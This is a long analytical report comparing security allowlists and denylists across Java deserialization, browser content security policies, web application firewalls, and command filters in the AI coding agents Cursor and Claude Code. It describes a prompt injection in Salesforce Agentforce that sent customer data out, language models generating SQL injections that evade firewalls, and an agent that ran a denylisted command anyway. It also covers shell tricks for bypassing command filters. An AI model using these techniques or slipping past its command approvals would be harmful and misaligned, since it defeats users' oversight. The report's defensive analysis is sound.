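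### Why nobody could finish the lists

Whether a class is dangerous depends on what else the application can load. In *JANUS*, a study of defences against these attacks, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the deployed libraries and the Java version determine which chains work, and that attackers can get past a filter for known gadgets by using a different chain. Jackson's maintainers cannot see which of the many thousands of public Java libraries a company has combined, let alone its private code. XStream's security policy, in a copy kept by Debian, explicitly limits the maintainers' responsibility to XStream itself and its combination with Java's standard classes. Whoever adds other libraries has to configure the security framework properly.

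Even a complete blocklist could become incomplete when a library changed. Sayar and colleagues ran 256,515 experiments, combining 19 public exploits with different versions of 14 libraries and 147 versions of Java, to learn when gadgets appeared and disappeared. They found that a change as innocent as making a class public could create a gadget. A developer who makes such a change has no reason to tell Jackson or XStream, and may not know it matters. When library authors removed gadgets, they took almost six years on average.

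An application's developer is much better placed to write an allowlist, because the developer knows which classes the application stores. The developers of Spring Security, a login and access-control framework, wrote one in 2017, two years before Jackson had a validator. According to Spring's *CVE-2017-4995*, they let Jackson build only classes they had explicitly mapped, which protected the framework from gadgets they did not know about.

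### Flaws found after the switch

XStream's news page records four vulnerabilities after version 1.4.18, one in January 2022, two that December and one in November 2024. All four allowed denial of service, meaning an attacker could crash or stall the program but not take it over. In one, the attacker sent deeply nested lists. An allowlist does little against this, because ordinary programs need lists.

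Jackson at first looked similar. Continuent's *Jackson Denial of Service and Resource Exhaustion threats* lists five advisories, numbered from 2021 to 2025, that affected the copy of Jackson in the company's database software. All five concern denial of service or resource exhaustion. Saloranta (2021) announced the fix for the earliest one in *Jackson 2.12.6 and 2.13.1 patch releases*, and told users that the flaw almost certainly did not affect their security but that scanning tools would soon report it as a catastrophe.

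In June 2026, however, the project published seven advisories from a single researcher, two of which concerned the allowlist itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54512* (2026) explains that when one Java type contained another, as in a list of orders, the validator checked only the outer type, so an attacker could get a forbidden class built by naming it as the content of a permitted list. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54513* describes the second flaw, an optional rule that accepted any array (a fixed-length sequence of objects) without checking what it contained. Either flaw could let an attacker run code if the application had default typing or an equivalent turned on and a usable gadget in its libraries.

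Foojay's *7 New Vulnerabilities in Jackson in One Day* (2026) dates the first of these flaws to version 2.10, the release that introduced the validator. The flaw had therefore gone unreported for more than six years, as an overly broad allowlist entry can. But making the validator check the inner type as well closed that route for every class, known or unknown, whereas each entry in the old denylist had closed it for only one class.

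A third flaw came from a new denylist that the maintainers added after the switch. When a developer lets the data name the class for a particular field and supplies no validator, Jackson uses a default one. OSV's *CVE-2026-83557* (2026), published on September 1, says this default rejects a short list of overly general declared types and accepts everything else. The list included Serializable, an interface that many Java classes implement, but not Comparable, which is about as common. Nobody has found a way to run code through this gap alone, and OSV rates its severity as medium. The omission dated from version 2.11, released in April 2020.

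### What the switch cost users

The day after Jackson 2.10.0 came out, a user reported in the project's forum that the new validator raised an error when built with no permitted classes, and that he had gone back to the one that permits everything. Saloranta (2019) replied in *How to use enableDefaultTyping in 2.10.0?* that this was "a very important point, regarding security". Some frameworks supplied an allowlist for their users. RESTEasy, a toolkit for web services, added a default one when it moved to Jackson 2.10, as Soldano (2020) explains in *RESTEasy default white-list based PolymorphicTypeValidator extension*.

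XStream's change was more abrupt. The release note warned that programs without a configured allowlist would "fail with certainty". Axon, a Java framework that used XStream to store events and messages, had kept XStream's default settings. In the discussion under Axon's *Bump xstream from 1.4.17 to 1.4.18*, one of its developers preferred to block everything by default but saw that this would break existing applications. The team added a way to derive an allowlist from an application's own packages. For users who configured nothing, Axon logged a warning that the setup was insecure and permitted all types, which kept their applications working but removed even the old denylist.

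Atlassian's *Security overview* (2025) describes a more gradual way to move to an allowlist. Atlassian's add-on for XStream uses an allowlist by default but has a denylist mode for older applications. Developers can run an application in that mode, log which classes it uses, and then permit only those. Four years after XStream's switch, Atlassian still saw a need for the denylist.

### What the advisory counts cannot show

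The allowlist probably explains only part of XStream's drop from 29 vulnerabilities in nine months to four in the following three years. The denylist had been the fallback since 2014, yet the news page records only three security fixes between then and November 2020. The denylist was no better in those years. Probably few researchers were looking, and others began searching once the first new chains appeared. Some of them would have moved on after August 2021 whatever the maintainers did.

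The rules for counting also changed. Jackson used to receive an advisory for a gadget in a third-party library, but its maintainers have accepted none of that kind since the end of 2021. If an Axon user who permits all types is attacked today, the fault lies in the application's configuration, so XStream's count stays the same. Part of the fall therefore reflects a shift of responsibility from the libraries to their users.

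Jackson's quiet years were also misleading because the validator's flaws were there all along. Foojay's article presents the June 2026 batch as an example of AI-assisted security research, but it gives no details of how the researcher worked and promotes a company that sells patches for old versions. A reader's comment under the article instead blames Jackson's long trouble with deserialization. If AI does make such searches easier, advisory counts from before and after its arrival are also not comparable.

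The counts also leave out applications that never upgraded. XStream 1.4.18 fixed fourteen flaws. More than 18 months later, on March 10, 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added one of them to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to stack.watch's *Xstream Xstream*.

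## Allowlists of script sources in web browsers

Jackson and XStream moved to allowlists because nobody could list every dangerous Java class. In 2011, browser makers began testing an allowlist against a similar problem, unwanted code in web pages. A 2016 study of the whole public web found that most policies built on this allowlist gave no protection.

The problem is cross-site scripting (XSS). Suppose a forum displays visitors' comments without cleaning them properly. If an attacker posts a comment containing a script, the browser of anyone who opens the page runs it as if the forum's developers had written it. The script can then read what the victim can see on the forum and act in the victim's name.

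Content Security Policy (CSP) is a second defence in case the cleaning fails. The server sends a policy with the page, and the browser enforces it. In its traditional form, the policy lists the hosts that may supply scripts, such as the site itself and a company that measures its traffic. The browser blocks scripts from any other host. It also blocks inline scripts, whose code is in the page itself, because an attacker's comment could contain one.

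### The 2016 study

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) measured how well these policies worked. The researchers, who were at Google, used a index of about 106 billion pages from its search engine and found CSP on about 1.7 million hosts, or 0.16% of the hosts in the index. A million of these ran one of five e-commerce applications and shared a handful of policies, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011 policies.

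They judged a policy ineffective if an attacker who had managed to insert text into the page could still run a script. Their tool checked automatically for four faults:

- The policy permitted all inline scripts, through a setting called `unsafe-inline`.
- It permitted scripts from any host, for example through a wildcard.
- It did not restrict plugins such as Flash, which could also run scripts.
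- It listed a host that served something an attacker could use to run a script.

| Policies examined by Weichselbaum and colleagues | Number | All inline scripts | Any host | Plugins | Unsafe listed host | Ineffective in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 84.38% | 22.12% | 12.04% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced policies aimed at XSS | 22,425 | 87.63% | 21.48% | 9.4% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
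| Strict policies | 2,437 | 0% | 0% | 14.28% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

Loosely written policies account for most of the 94.72% figure. If a policy allows all inline scripts, the hosts it lists hardly matter. The researchers suggest that many sites allowed all inline scripts because they would otherwise have had to rewrite large parts of their code, and that some were still in transition.

The strict policies are a better test of allowlists because they avoided `unsafe-inline` and wildcards. Of these 2,437 policies, 1,015 still listed an unsafe host. Reading such a policy would not reveal the fault, because it lies in what a third party's server offers. The true share was probably higher, since the tool searched for only a few kinds of unsafe content. The plugin fault matters much less today because browsers have dropped Flash.

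### What a listed host can do

Most of the unsafe hosts offered JSONP, an old way of sharing data between websites. A page requests data from a host and names one of its own functions, and the host returns a short script that passes the data to that function. If the host accepts almost anything as the name, an attacker can make it return a script of their choosing, which the browser runs because the host is on the allowlist. Weichselbaum and colleagues found JSONP services on 194,908 domains. In 39% of the JSONP bypasses, an attacker could run arbitrary code. In the rest, an attacker could call functions already on the page, which the researchers consider about as harmful.

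AngularJS, a popular library for building web pages, was available from 101,330 domains, some of which may also be in the previous count. AngularJS looks for templates in the page's text and executes the instructions in them. An attacker who can insert text into a page can therefore load the library from a host on the allowlist and write the attack as a template. The site itself doesn't have to use AngularJS, just as a Java program doesn't have to use the classes in a gadget chain.

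JSONP and AngularJS don't endanger the hosts that offer them, so the hosts' owners have no particular reason to remove them and may never have heard of CSP. Of the 15 most commonly listed hosts, 12 allowed a full bypass, and two more allowed one if the policy also let scripts turn text into code. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google, where the researchers worked. The researchers estimated that even if the ten most important hosts removed their JSONP services and copies of AngularJS, attackers could still use the remaining hosts to bypass 66% of all policies.

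Longer allowlists were easier to bypass. The median policy listed 12 hosts and the longest 512. Very short lists were still fairly safe, but the researchers could get past 94.8% of policies with 12 hosts.

A developer who lists a host usually wants one or two scripts from it, but the entry permits everything the host serves, including files its owner adds later. An allowlist is therefore only as narrow as the most powerful thing each entry permits, and an overly broad entry causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. The same fault has affected coding assistants whose allowlists named commands with many uses, and an OpenAI evaluation sandbox that in 2026 permitted a package mirror, a server that supplies copies of software packages.

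The second version of CSP lets a developer narrow an entry to a single folder or file on a host. However, to protect users' privacy, browsers stop checking the folder or file after a redirect. If any listed host has a page that redirects visitors to an address they supply, an attacker can use that page to reach other files on a host the developer meant to trust only in part. Such pages are common, for example in login systems, so Weichselbaum and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on these narrower entries for security.

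### Hosts that change owners

An entry can also become dangerous when its domain expires and somebody else registers it. Roth, Barron and colleagues, in *Complex Security Policy?*, used the Internet Archive to trace the policies of 10,000 popular domains over time. They found that attackers could get past some seemingly secure allowlists through expired or mistyped domains.

In 2025 the security company Noma found an expired domain on the allowlist in the content security policy of Agentforce, a product companies use to run AI agents on their Salesforce customer records. An attacker could plant a prompt injection in a web form for sales enquiries, and the agent would follow it when an employee later asked about the enquiry. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the attacker could buy the domain cheaply and have customer data sent there.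 The allowlist failed to limit where data could go, which is a different failure from letting in a malicious script. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that Salesforce took back control of the domain and now stops its agents from sending output to any address outside a list of trusted ones. This list is also an allowlist, so Salesforce will have to keep checking it for expired domains.

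### Trusting scripts instead of hosts

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that sites mark individual scripts as trusted instead of listing hosts, using two features that CSP already had. One is the nonce, a random token that the server generates anew for each page it sends. The server puts the token in the policy and on every script the developers placed in the page, and the browser runs only scripts that carry it. An attacker who inserts a script cannot guess the token, so the browser blocks the script even if it comes from a host the site normally uses.

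The other feature is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a script's contents. The policy lists the hashes of permitted inline scripts, and changing a single character of a script changes its hash. Hashes suit fixed scripts, while tokens also work for scripts whose contents vary.

A policy of this kind is still an allowlist, but each entry covers one script instead of a whole host.

Requiring a token on every script would break many sites, because scripts often load further scripts that don't carry one. The researchers therefore proposed a setting called `strict-dynamic`, under which the browser also trusts any script that a trusted script loads. But if an attacker can influence the address from which a trusted script loads another, the browser will run whatever is there, whereas a list of hosts would have limited the attacker to scripts on those hosts. The researchers had studied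 hundreds of XSS bugs inside Google and expected the new policies to stop a large majority.

The paper's case study was Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. Its team introduced a host-based policy in February 2015 and had to make five major changes to it that year as the application and its libraries changed. The list grew to 15 long entries and still included at least one JSONP service. After switching to tokens and `strict-dynamic`, the team had made no further changes by the time the paper appeared.

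Tokens work only if the server changes them. *The Nonce-nce of Web Security* (2023) found that 598 of 2,271 sites using tokens sent the same token more than once. Web caches can cause this because they save finished pages, including the tokens, to serve them faster. An attacker who learns a reused token can put it on a malicious script.

Google has kept host allowlists for a different purpose. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* about CSP, a site can send two policies, and the browser then runs only scripts that satisfy both. Google's main web frameworks send one policy with tokens and another with a list of reviewed hosts. Weichselbaum (2024) writes in *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security* that the list protects against tampering with outside code and is "not intended to mitigate XSS". A list can also stop Google's own developers from adding scripts from unreviewed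 sites. Imperfect entries are good enough for this, because a developer adding a script is not searching the listed hosts for a way around the policy.

Google's *Secure by Design* reports that hundreds of Google applications built on these frameworks together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. Token-based policies can account for only part of this low rate, because they are one of 21 security controls that the frameworks switch on automatically.

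### Adoption since 2016

CSP is now much more common. In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) found it on 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that answered his crawler on June 13, 2026, or 20.8%. In August 2015 he counted 1,365 such sites. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 annual web survey gives a similar share, 21.9%.

The strength of the policies has improved less. The three surveys below used different samples, and Helme counted settings across all policies, including those that do not restrict scripts. According to HTTP Archive, sites now use CSP mostly to require encrypted connections and to control which other sites may display their pages in a frame.

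| Setting | Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016: script rules | HTTP Archive, 2025: script rules | Helme, June 2026: all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unsafe-inline` | 87.26% | 92% | 46.8% |
| `unsafe-eval` (scripts may turn text into code) | 81.65% | 77% | 41.9% |
| Tokens | 0.92% | about 20% | 24.7% |
| `strict-dynamic` | newly proposed | about 10% | 1.6% |

The clearest change is that tokens spread from under 1% of script rules to about a fifth. The figures for `unsafe-inline` overstate the problem, because current browsers ignore that setting when the policy also contains a token, and many sites keep it only for old browsers. But even if every policy with a token also had `unsafe-inline`, about 72% of the script rules in HTTP Archive's survey would have the setting without a token to cancel it.

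Neither of the newer surveys tested what the listed hosts serve, so neither updates the 2016 finding that 41.65% of strict policies listed an unsafe host. Several hosts that allowed a bypass in 2016, including www.google.com, are still among the most commonly listed. Helme's crawler checks only homepages, and he notes that many customers of his company, Report URI, protect only sensitive areas such as account and payment pages.

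Sites keep `unsafe-inline` mainly because removing it can break them. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* explains that a developer first has to find every inline script and style on every page, including those that outside services add. It calls leaving the setting in place "the rational choice" for someone who cannot do this. Report URI sells a service that finds such scripts, but independent research supports the point. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) reports that an earlier study by Steffens and colleagues found that 86% of sites needed `unsafe-inline` because scripts on their pages added inline event handlers, which are pieces of code that run when, for example, a user clicks a button.

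A later experiment was more encouraging. Ren (2024), in *Toward Secure Content Security Policy Deployment*, added four of Google's token-based policies to pages from 7,032 of the most popular sites, in a mode that records violations without blocking them. At least one of the policies would have worked on every page visited on 62.88% of the sites, and two repeat crawls gave nearly the same result. The weakest of the four accepts event handlers if the policy lists their hashes, which probably explains part of the difference from the 86%. Ren reports that only 21.76% of the sites could use the two stronger versions on every page visited.

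Ren's experiment suggests that far more sites could make the change than have done so. In Helme's larger sample, which includes many less-popular sites, 41,936 sites used tokens, about 5% of those that responded.

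## Automated search against web application firewalls

A web application firewall is a program in front of a website that reads each incoming request and rejects those that resemble known attacks. It acts earlier than a content security policy, which browsers enforce after the website has sent its page. Site owners use these firewalls because their applications may have flaws that nobody has found or fixed yet.

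A typical firewall rule specifies a part of the request, a pattern to look for and an action. For example, it may block any request in which a form field contains the database command for deleting a table. The firewall forwards every request that matches no rule, so it is a denylist. Many firewalls build on the Core Rule Set, a collection of attack patterns from OWASP. *ModSec-Learn* (2024) counts 319 rules in one version. Sixty of them target SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the application passes them to its database.

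Researchers can send a firewall hundreds of thousands of inputs and log every response, so they can measure whether an automated search finds gaps in the filter without an expert guiding each attempt. Orange Tsai's fuzzer had already found faults in URL parsers automatically. Some of the firewall experiments add success rates and a baseline.

### One guided run against a hundred unguided ones

Most of these programs repeatedly vary an input, observe how the filter responds, and keep the variations that help the input get past it. *WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio and Costa, 2020) tested how much the filter's response contributes to the search.

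The experiment tested nine filters, all machine-learning classifiers that scored how likely an input was to be an attack. A program started from a single SQL injection that every filter recognised with full confidence. It applied seven kinds of change that alter an injection's text but not its effect on the database, such as changing the case of letters. The program always continued from the lowest-scoring version and discarded changes that did not lower the score.

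Demetrio and Costa also tested a program that made the same kinds of changes at random. They compared the best of its 100 runs against each classifier with a single guided run. The guided search got past all nine classifiers. Random changes quickly weakened some of them but failed against the four versions of SQLiGoT, a classifier that represents a query as a graph of its parts, because almost any random change left SQLiGoT's score high.

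The experiment favoured the attacker, because Demetrio and Costa had trained most of the classifiers themselves, on data they had generated, and a deployed firewall doesn't normally show visitors its score. They also measured how well ModSecurity, a popular open-source firewall, detected ordinary injections, but did not run their search against it.

An outsider usually learns only whether a request passed. Demetrio and Costa explain that this makes searching harder, because nearly every variation of a blocked input is also blocked, so a search program gets no sign that it is getting closer. They describe how Appelt and colleagues dealt with this earlier by estimating how close each blocked input was to passing. Other programs learn which fragments of an input cause the block. *RAT* (2023) used reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error, against firewalls with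 written rules, and found it more stable and efficient than an earlier learning method. The program in *Checklist-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive SQL Injection Detection with Dynamic WAF Evasion* records blocked keywords to avoid wasting attempts on them. The Black Hat slides *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice in Intelligently Bypassing WAF* (2022) report that human testers do much the same.

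### Requests that the firewall misreads

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) left the attack text unchanged and varied the rest of the request. They had checked that all five firewalls blocked the plain version of each attack, so any bypass would come from a parser mismatch rather than a missing rule. For instance, a web form with several fields can arrive as one block of text with a separator between the fields. If the firewall and the application interpret the separator differently, the firewall may skip a part that the application reads.

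The researchers wrote grammars describing what a request can look like, then ran a fuzzer unattended for several hours. It sent 373,670 requests through the firewalls to small test applications built with popular web frameworks. After removing duplicates and changes that contributed nothing, the researchers had 1,207 distinct bypasses, counted separately for each pairing of firewall and framework. The bypasses worked against Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity. The abstract also lists Amazon's AWS firewall, but the detailed results record no bypass of it.

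The study shows that an unattended program can find many parser mismatches in a few hours, even though the program's designers don't describe using the firewall's responses to choose the next request. The study's figures don't give a success rate, because the researchers merged the many requests that succeeded for the same reason. The study also didn't compare the program with another search method.

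Akhavani and colleagues counted a request as a bypass only if the application's framework recovered the attack text intact. If passing the firewall had been enough, more than half of the altered requests could have counted as successes, because most firewalls let through malformed requests they cannot parse. Letting these requests through is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. It often does little harm, because the application cannot read them either.

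The researchers also looked at password-reset pages on about 50 popular websites. Most used the simplest format for web forms, and more than 90% also accepted the format with separators. An attacker can therefore often choose the format the firewall reads less reliably.

### Language models as attackers

The largest of these experiments used language models to write SQL injections. In *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026) generated 240,000 injections with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and ran about 2.2 million tests against ten firewalls. Six of these were ModSecurity and Coraza, a newer program that uses the same Core Rule Set, each at three levels of strictness. The other four were two machine-learning research prototypes and the commercial products of Cloudflare and AWS.

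Karakoc and Yilmaz built two systems. RADAGAS gives a model examples of known attacks, then discards any injection the model writes that fails on a test database or too closely resembles an earlier one. In RefleXQLi, one model plans and writes an injection, and a second model judges it and sends back reasons for rejecting it. The baselines were a simulation of the long-established testing tool SQLMap, GPT-4o without special instructions, and a reconstruction of GenSQLi, an earlier system based on GPT-4o.

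| Share of injections that passed | SQLMap simulation | GPT-4o alone | GenSQLi | RefleXQLi | RADAGAS with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain (prototype) | 38.18% | 60.28% | 56.98% | 85.77% | 74.56% |
| CNN-WAF (prototype) | 50.72% | 51.16% | 57.40% | 70.01% | 61.72% |
| ModSecurity, lowest level | 12.94% | 0.54% | 16.26% | 5.70% | 0% |
| ModSecurity, stricter levels | 0% | 0% | 0.26–0.28% | 0% | 0% |
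| Coraza, lowest level | 11.54% | 0.32% | 14.74% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Coraza, stricter levels | 0% | 0% | 2.08–2.10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloudflare | 13.70% | 7.28% | 20.58% | 10.39% | 49.50% |
| AWS | 14.96% | 0.92% | 16.18% | 33.00% | 0% |
| Average of the ten firewalls | 14.2% | 12.1% | 18.7% | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Average as published | 15.01% | 12.90% | 20.35% | 21.21% | 22.73% |

RADAGAS with GPT-4o ranks third across the ten firewalls. The published average puts RADAGAS first, but it also counts the test database as an eleventh target, so an injection raises the score just by running on the database. RADAGAS also had an advantage over the baselines because its figures come from the best of 24 settings, while each baseline had one.

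The type of firewall mattered more than the system attacking it. The prototypes let through a large share of every system's attacks, while the stricter written rules stopped almost all of them but tend to block more legitimate requests. At the lowest level of strictness, GPT-4o alone did much worse than the simulated SQLMap, whose attack patterns come from human experts. A rate of 0.28% still means that 14 of GenSQLi's 5,000 injections got through.

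Expert knowledge also helped the language models. Karakoc and Yilmaz took 11 injections from the GenSQLi paper. Sent unchanged, these scored 28.93% on the published measure, higher than any of the systems had scored without them. When RefleXQLi used them as starting points for an unguided search, it scored 35.78%. About half of its attempts succeeded against ModSecurity's lowest level and against AWS, but none passed ModSecurity's stricter levels.

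These results probably understate what a current system could do. None of the models received the target firewall's responses while writing, so the experiment omitted the feedback that had been decisive for Demetrio and Costa. The models were also old when the paper appeared in 2026.

Many of the recorded bypasses would have done no damage. The researchers inspected all 813 GenSQLi injections that passed ModSecurity's lowest level and found that 11.2% were malformed and 29.3% were trivially true statements that posed no real threat. They also report separately how many injections passed each firewall and how many ran on the database, so the rates do not show how many did both.

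### Limits on attempts and feedback

Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes a tester that adapted each request according to what the firewall had blocked or passed, which let it explore variations that a fixed test might miss. The test covered six categories of attack in a staging environment, a copy of the system set aside for tests. Pass-or-block answers were enough for the tester to find some gaps that the company considered "worth fixing".

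When each answer carries so little information, a search needs many attempts, and the defender can limit them. Keissy Bod, writing for the security company Quarkslab, describes layers that a firewall applies before it checks a request against its attack patterns. One slows or blocks clients that send too many requests in a short time, and another considers the sender's history. A sender on the firewall's block list gets the same refusal whatever the request contains, so the sender learns nothing about the rules from further attempts.

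Such limits work best against a fast search from one place. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that some automated campaigns against websites run slowly enough to stay under the thresholds. An attacker can also practise on a copy of the firewall, where the real site's limits do not apply. ModSecurity and the Core Rule Set are public, and Karakoc and Yilmaz tested the two commercial firewalls through their own private accounts. A bypass found on a copy may fail on the real site if its owner has changed the rules.

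### What the vendors repaired

All the affected vendors acknowledged the reports from Akhavani and colleagues. Google paid a reward, and Cloudflare said it was working on a fix. Microsoft was already retiring the affected rule set, and its replacement addressed the flaws. ModSecurity's maintainers also acknowledged the bypasses, but similar faults have since turned up in the software. In July 2026 Red Hat (2026) recorded a bypass in how versions before 3.0.16 handled forms with separators, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-52761 ModSecurity* (2026) describes another caused by incorrect character conversion.

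Akhavani and colleagues proposed a more general fix, a program that sits in front of the firewall, accepts only requests following the published standard, and rewrites them in a uniform way. They tested it on 63 bypasses from all 12 classes they had found for forms with separators. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. The program is in effect an allowlist of request formats. It handles only one format so far, and the researchers acknowledge that some vendors tolerate irregular requests because their customers' software sends them.

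A defense can also allowlist the database queries themselves. Demetrio and Costa describe AMNESIA, a tool by Halfond and Orso that models all the queries an application can generate and checks each incoming query against the model. An attack can still succeed if the model is too broad or the attack has the same structure as a legitimate query.

Others have tried to improve the denylist. *ModSec-Learn* replaced the severity scores that experts assign to the Core Rule Set's rules with weights learned from data, and reports that detection improved by more than 45% with 1% of legitimate requests wrongly blocked. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) trained a similar system on injections designed to evade it. *GenXSS* (2025) tested language models at writing both attacks and new rules. But adding rules this way makes the list harder to maintain. When Fu and Williams (2026) let a model keep adding rules, it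 produced more than 750 from 5,000 requests.

In October 2026, Cloudflare introduced a way to compare each request with the website's response, which helps customers find attacks that passed the firewall and succeeded (Cloudflare, 2026). The same month, it announced a challenge that rewards outside researchers for finding bypasses (Cloudflare, 2026).

### Whether a firewall has to be complete

Defenders of web application firewalls can reply that a firewall is one layer of defense and was never meant to stop every attack. A bypass does harm only if the application behind the firewall also has a flaw. A developer can prevent most SQL injection by using prepared statements, which keep a visitor's text separate from the database command. On this view, a firewall is worth having if it stops routine attacks and makes the remaining ones take more effort.

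Cloudflare's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes this economic argument about a related filter for detecting bots. Bot operators could easily adjust their software to get past fixed rules, so Cloudflare now generates disposable rules from live traffic. According to SiliconANGLE, the company accepts that attackers can eventually solve a filter and wants each bypass to be obsolete before they can use it at scale. This is a sensible aim against attackers who need thousands of successful requests, but it offers less protection against an attacker who needs only one.

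The argument also depends on how much effort a search takes. Cloudflare writes that defences based on attack patterns suited a time when new attacks were scarce and variations took weeks to appear. Its standard was to deploy a rule within 12 hours of the first working demonstration of an attack, which it no longer considers fast enough. Cloudflare's *Adapting to AI penetration testing orchestrators* (2026) describes AI-run testing platforms as increasingly powerful tools for attacking exposed systems.

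Other vendors may be much slower. BetaNews' *Over half of public vulnerabilities bypass web application firewalls* reports an analysis by the security company Miggo, which found that leading vendors took an average of 41 days to publish a rule for a specific vulnerability. In its sample of more than 360 public vulnerabilities, 52% got past leading firewalls. Miggo promotes AI-tailored rules as the remedy. Its 52% is not comparable to Karakoc and Yilmaz's rate, because it is a share of vulnerabilities and theirs is a share of individual injections. The delay matters more for the economic argument than the bypass rate does, because exploit code typically appeared within hours and attackers could use it for weeks before a specific rule arrived.

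## Command filters in Cursor and Claude Code

The command filter in an AI coding assistant judges a shell command by its text, much as a web application firewall judges a request. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Both can edit files and run shell commands on a developer's computer, usually with the developer's access.

According to Cursor's *Agent Security* documentation page, terminal commands need the user's approval by default. An agent may need dozens of commands for one task, so many developers use a command filter to select some that can run automatically. With a denylist, the agent asks for approval only before running a listed command, while with an allowlist it asks before running any command not on the list. A bypass is usually a command that runs without the approval request the user expected.

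### Why shell commands are hard to filter

The text that a command filter checks might not contain the name of the program that eventually runs. Before starting a program, the shell removes quotation marks from the command line, replaces variables with their values and runs any nested commands. The program it starts may then start others, and a script file can have any name and contain any number of commands.

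In July 2025, the security company Backslash Security proposed a half-joking theorem that for every command on a Cursor denylist, there are infinitely many unlisted commands that do the same thing.

A URL filter can handle odd spellings of an IP address by converting each one to its number before comparing. A command filter can similarly undo some of the shell's rewriting, but commands in general have no single standard form to convert to. No program can determine, for every possible script, whether it will ever start a particular program. This is a basic result of computer science, so better engineering will not remove the difficulty.

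An allowlist can avoid most of the problem because it has to recognise only simple uses of a few commands and can prompt the user to approve every line it cannot fully parse. The allowlists in Cursor and Claude Code failed mostly because they approved lines that did more than the filters detected.

### Cursor's denylist

In July 2025, the Cursor user tumeden reported a bypass that involved no attacker, in *Agent Bypasses Denylist*. tumeden kept a long denylist so that the agent could run everything else automatically. The list included npm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages and starts programs built with them, because the agent kept starting tumeden's server when nobody wanted it. The agent still started the server by putting a server setting before `npm` in the command, which was apparently enough to get past the filter.

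Developers routinely write commands this way, so the agent may not have been trying to get around the list. The user didn't know how to reproduce the behaviour, and Cursor's forum staff passed the report to the company for review. One complaint is not enough to tell how often this happened, but it shows that ordinary variation in how people write commands could defeat the filter.

Later that month, Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025) described four classes of bypass:

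- The agent could encode a command so that its name did not appear in the text.
- It could run the command in a subshell, a second shell that the first one starts.
- It could put the command in a script file and run the script.
- It could add quotation marks that the shell removes but the filter did not.

Backslash Security accepts that the script case is partly intended behaviour, since few developers would want Cursor to refuse a long script because one line contains a listed command. But Cursor's agent can create and change most files in a project without asking, so it could write a listed command into a new script and run the script.

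Cursor first blamed the users' lists, arguing that also listing the common shells would have stopped the encoded and subshell versions. This is a reasonable answer to those two classes, but it fails against the fourth, because extra quotation marks disguise a shell's name as easily as any other. Backslash Security compared the argument to blaming someone for leaving one of 500 doors unlocked in a building advertised as secure.

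Cursor then told Backslash Security that it was "officially deprecating the denylist feature in release 1.3". Backslash Security has a commercial interest, since it sells a Cursor extension that the same article recommends as the best protection, but Cursor's own forum confirms the withdrawal. In the thread *Executes commands without permission*, another user, positron, complained that an agent in version 1.3.0 had deleted a file without permission. The reply said that "denylist is being deprecated" and asked positron to check the allowlist. Backslash Security later wrote that Cursor had removed the denylist completely.

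### Three flaws in Cursor's allowlist

Backslash Security advised users to switch to the allowlist until Cursor retired the denylist. The allowlist also had flaws, three of which became public within six months.

| Flaw in Cursor's allowlist | What the filter failed to treat as a command needing approval | Versions affected | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54131 | A command nested inside a permitted one | Before 1.3 | August 1, 2025 |
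| CVE-2025-62354 | A nested command written in a shorthand that the shell expands | 1.3.4 until 2.0 | November 26, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-22708 | Certain commands built into the shell itself | Before 2.3 | January 14, 2026 |

None of the three arose because a user had forgotten an entry, since a missing entry in an allowlist only makes the agent ask the user an extra question. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* (2025), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a case in which the user had allowed a command and the filter recognised it, but the shell also ran a second command inside the first that the filter missed. This is a parser mismatch like those in URL filters. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, the release in which it had said it would end the denylist, so a user who switched to an allowlist without upgrading still had a faulty filter.

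The repair did not cover every way of writing a nested command. *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), by HiddenLayer, another security company, attributes the next case to a "flaw in parsing logic." HiddenLayer reported the flaw on July 29, 2025. Cursor warned that a fix would take time, and HiddenLayer confirmed one on November 5. HiddenLayer rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10, which seems high for a flaw that affects only people who have turned off the default approvals and that an attacker normally has to trigger through prompt injection.

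Lisichkin (2026) explains in *The Agent Security Paradox* that CVE-2026-22708 involved a second check, in which Cursor sent each command to a server to determine whether it was an executable program. Some commands are built into the shell and are not separate programs. The server marked several of these built-in commands as safe, so they ran without approval even when the user's allowlist was empty.

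These commands can change environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* (2026), an attacker could use prompt injection to alter variables that influence trusted commands. A permitted command could then do something harmful without any change to its text. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, points out that the allowlist checked the command's name but not the setting that determined what the command would do.

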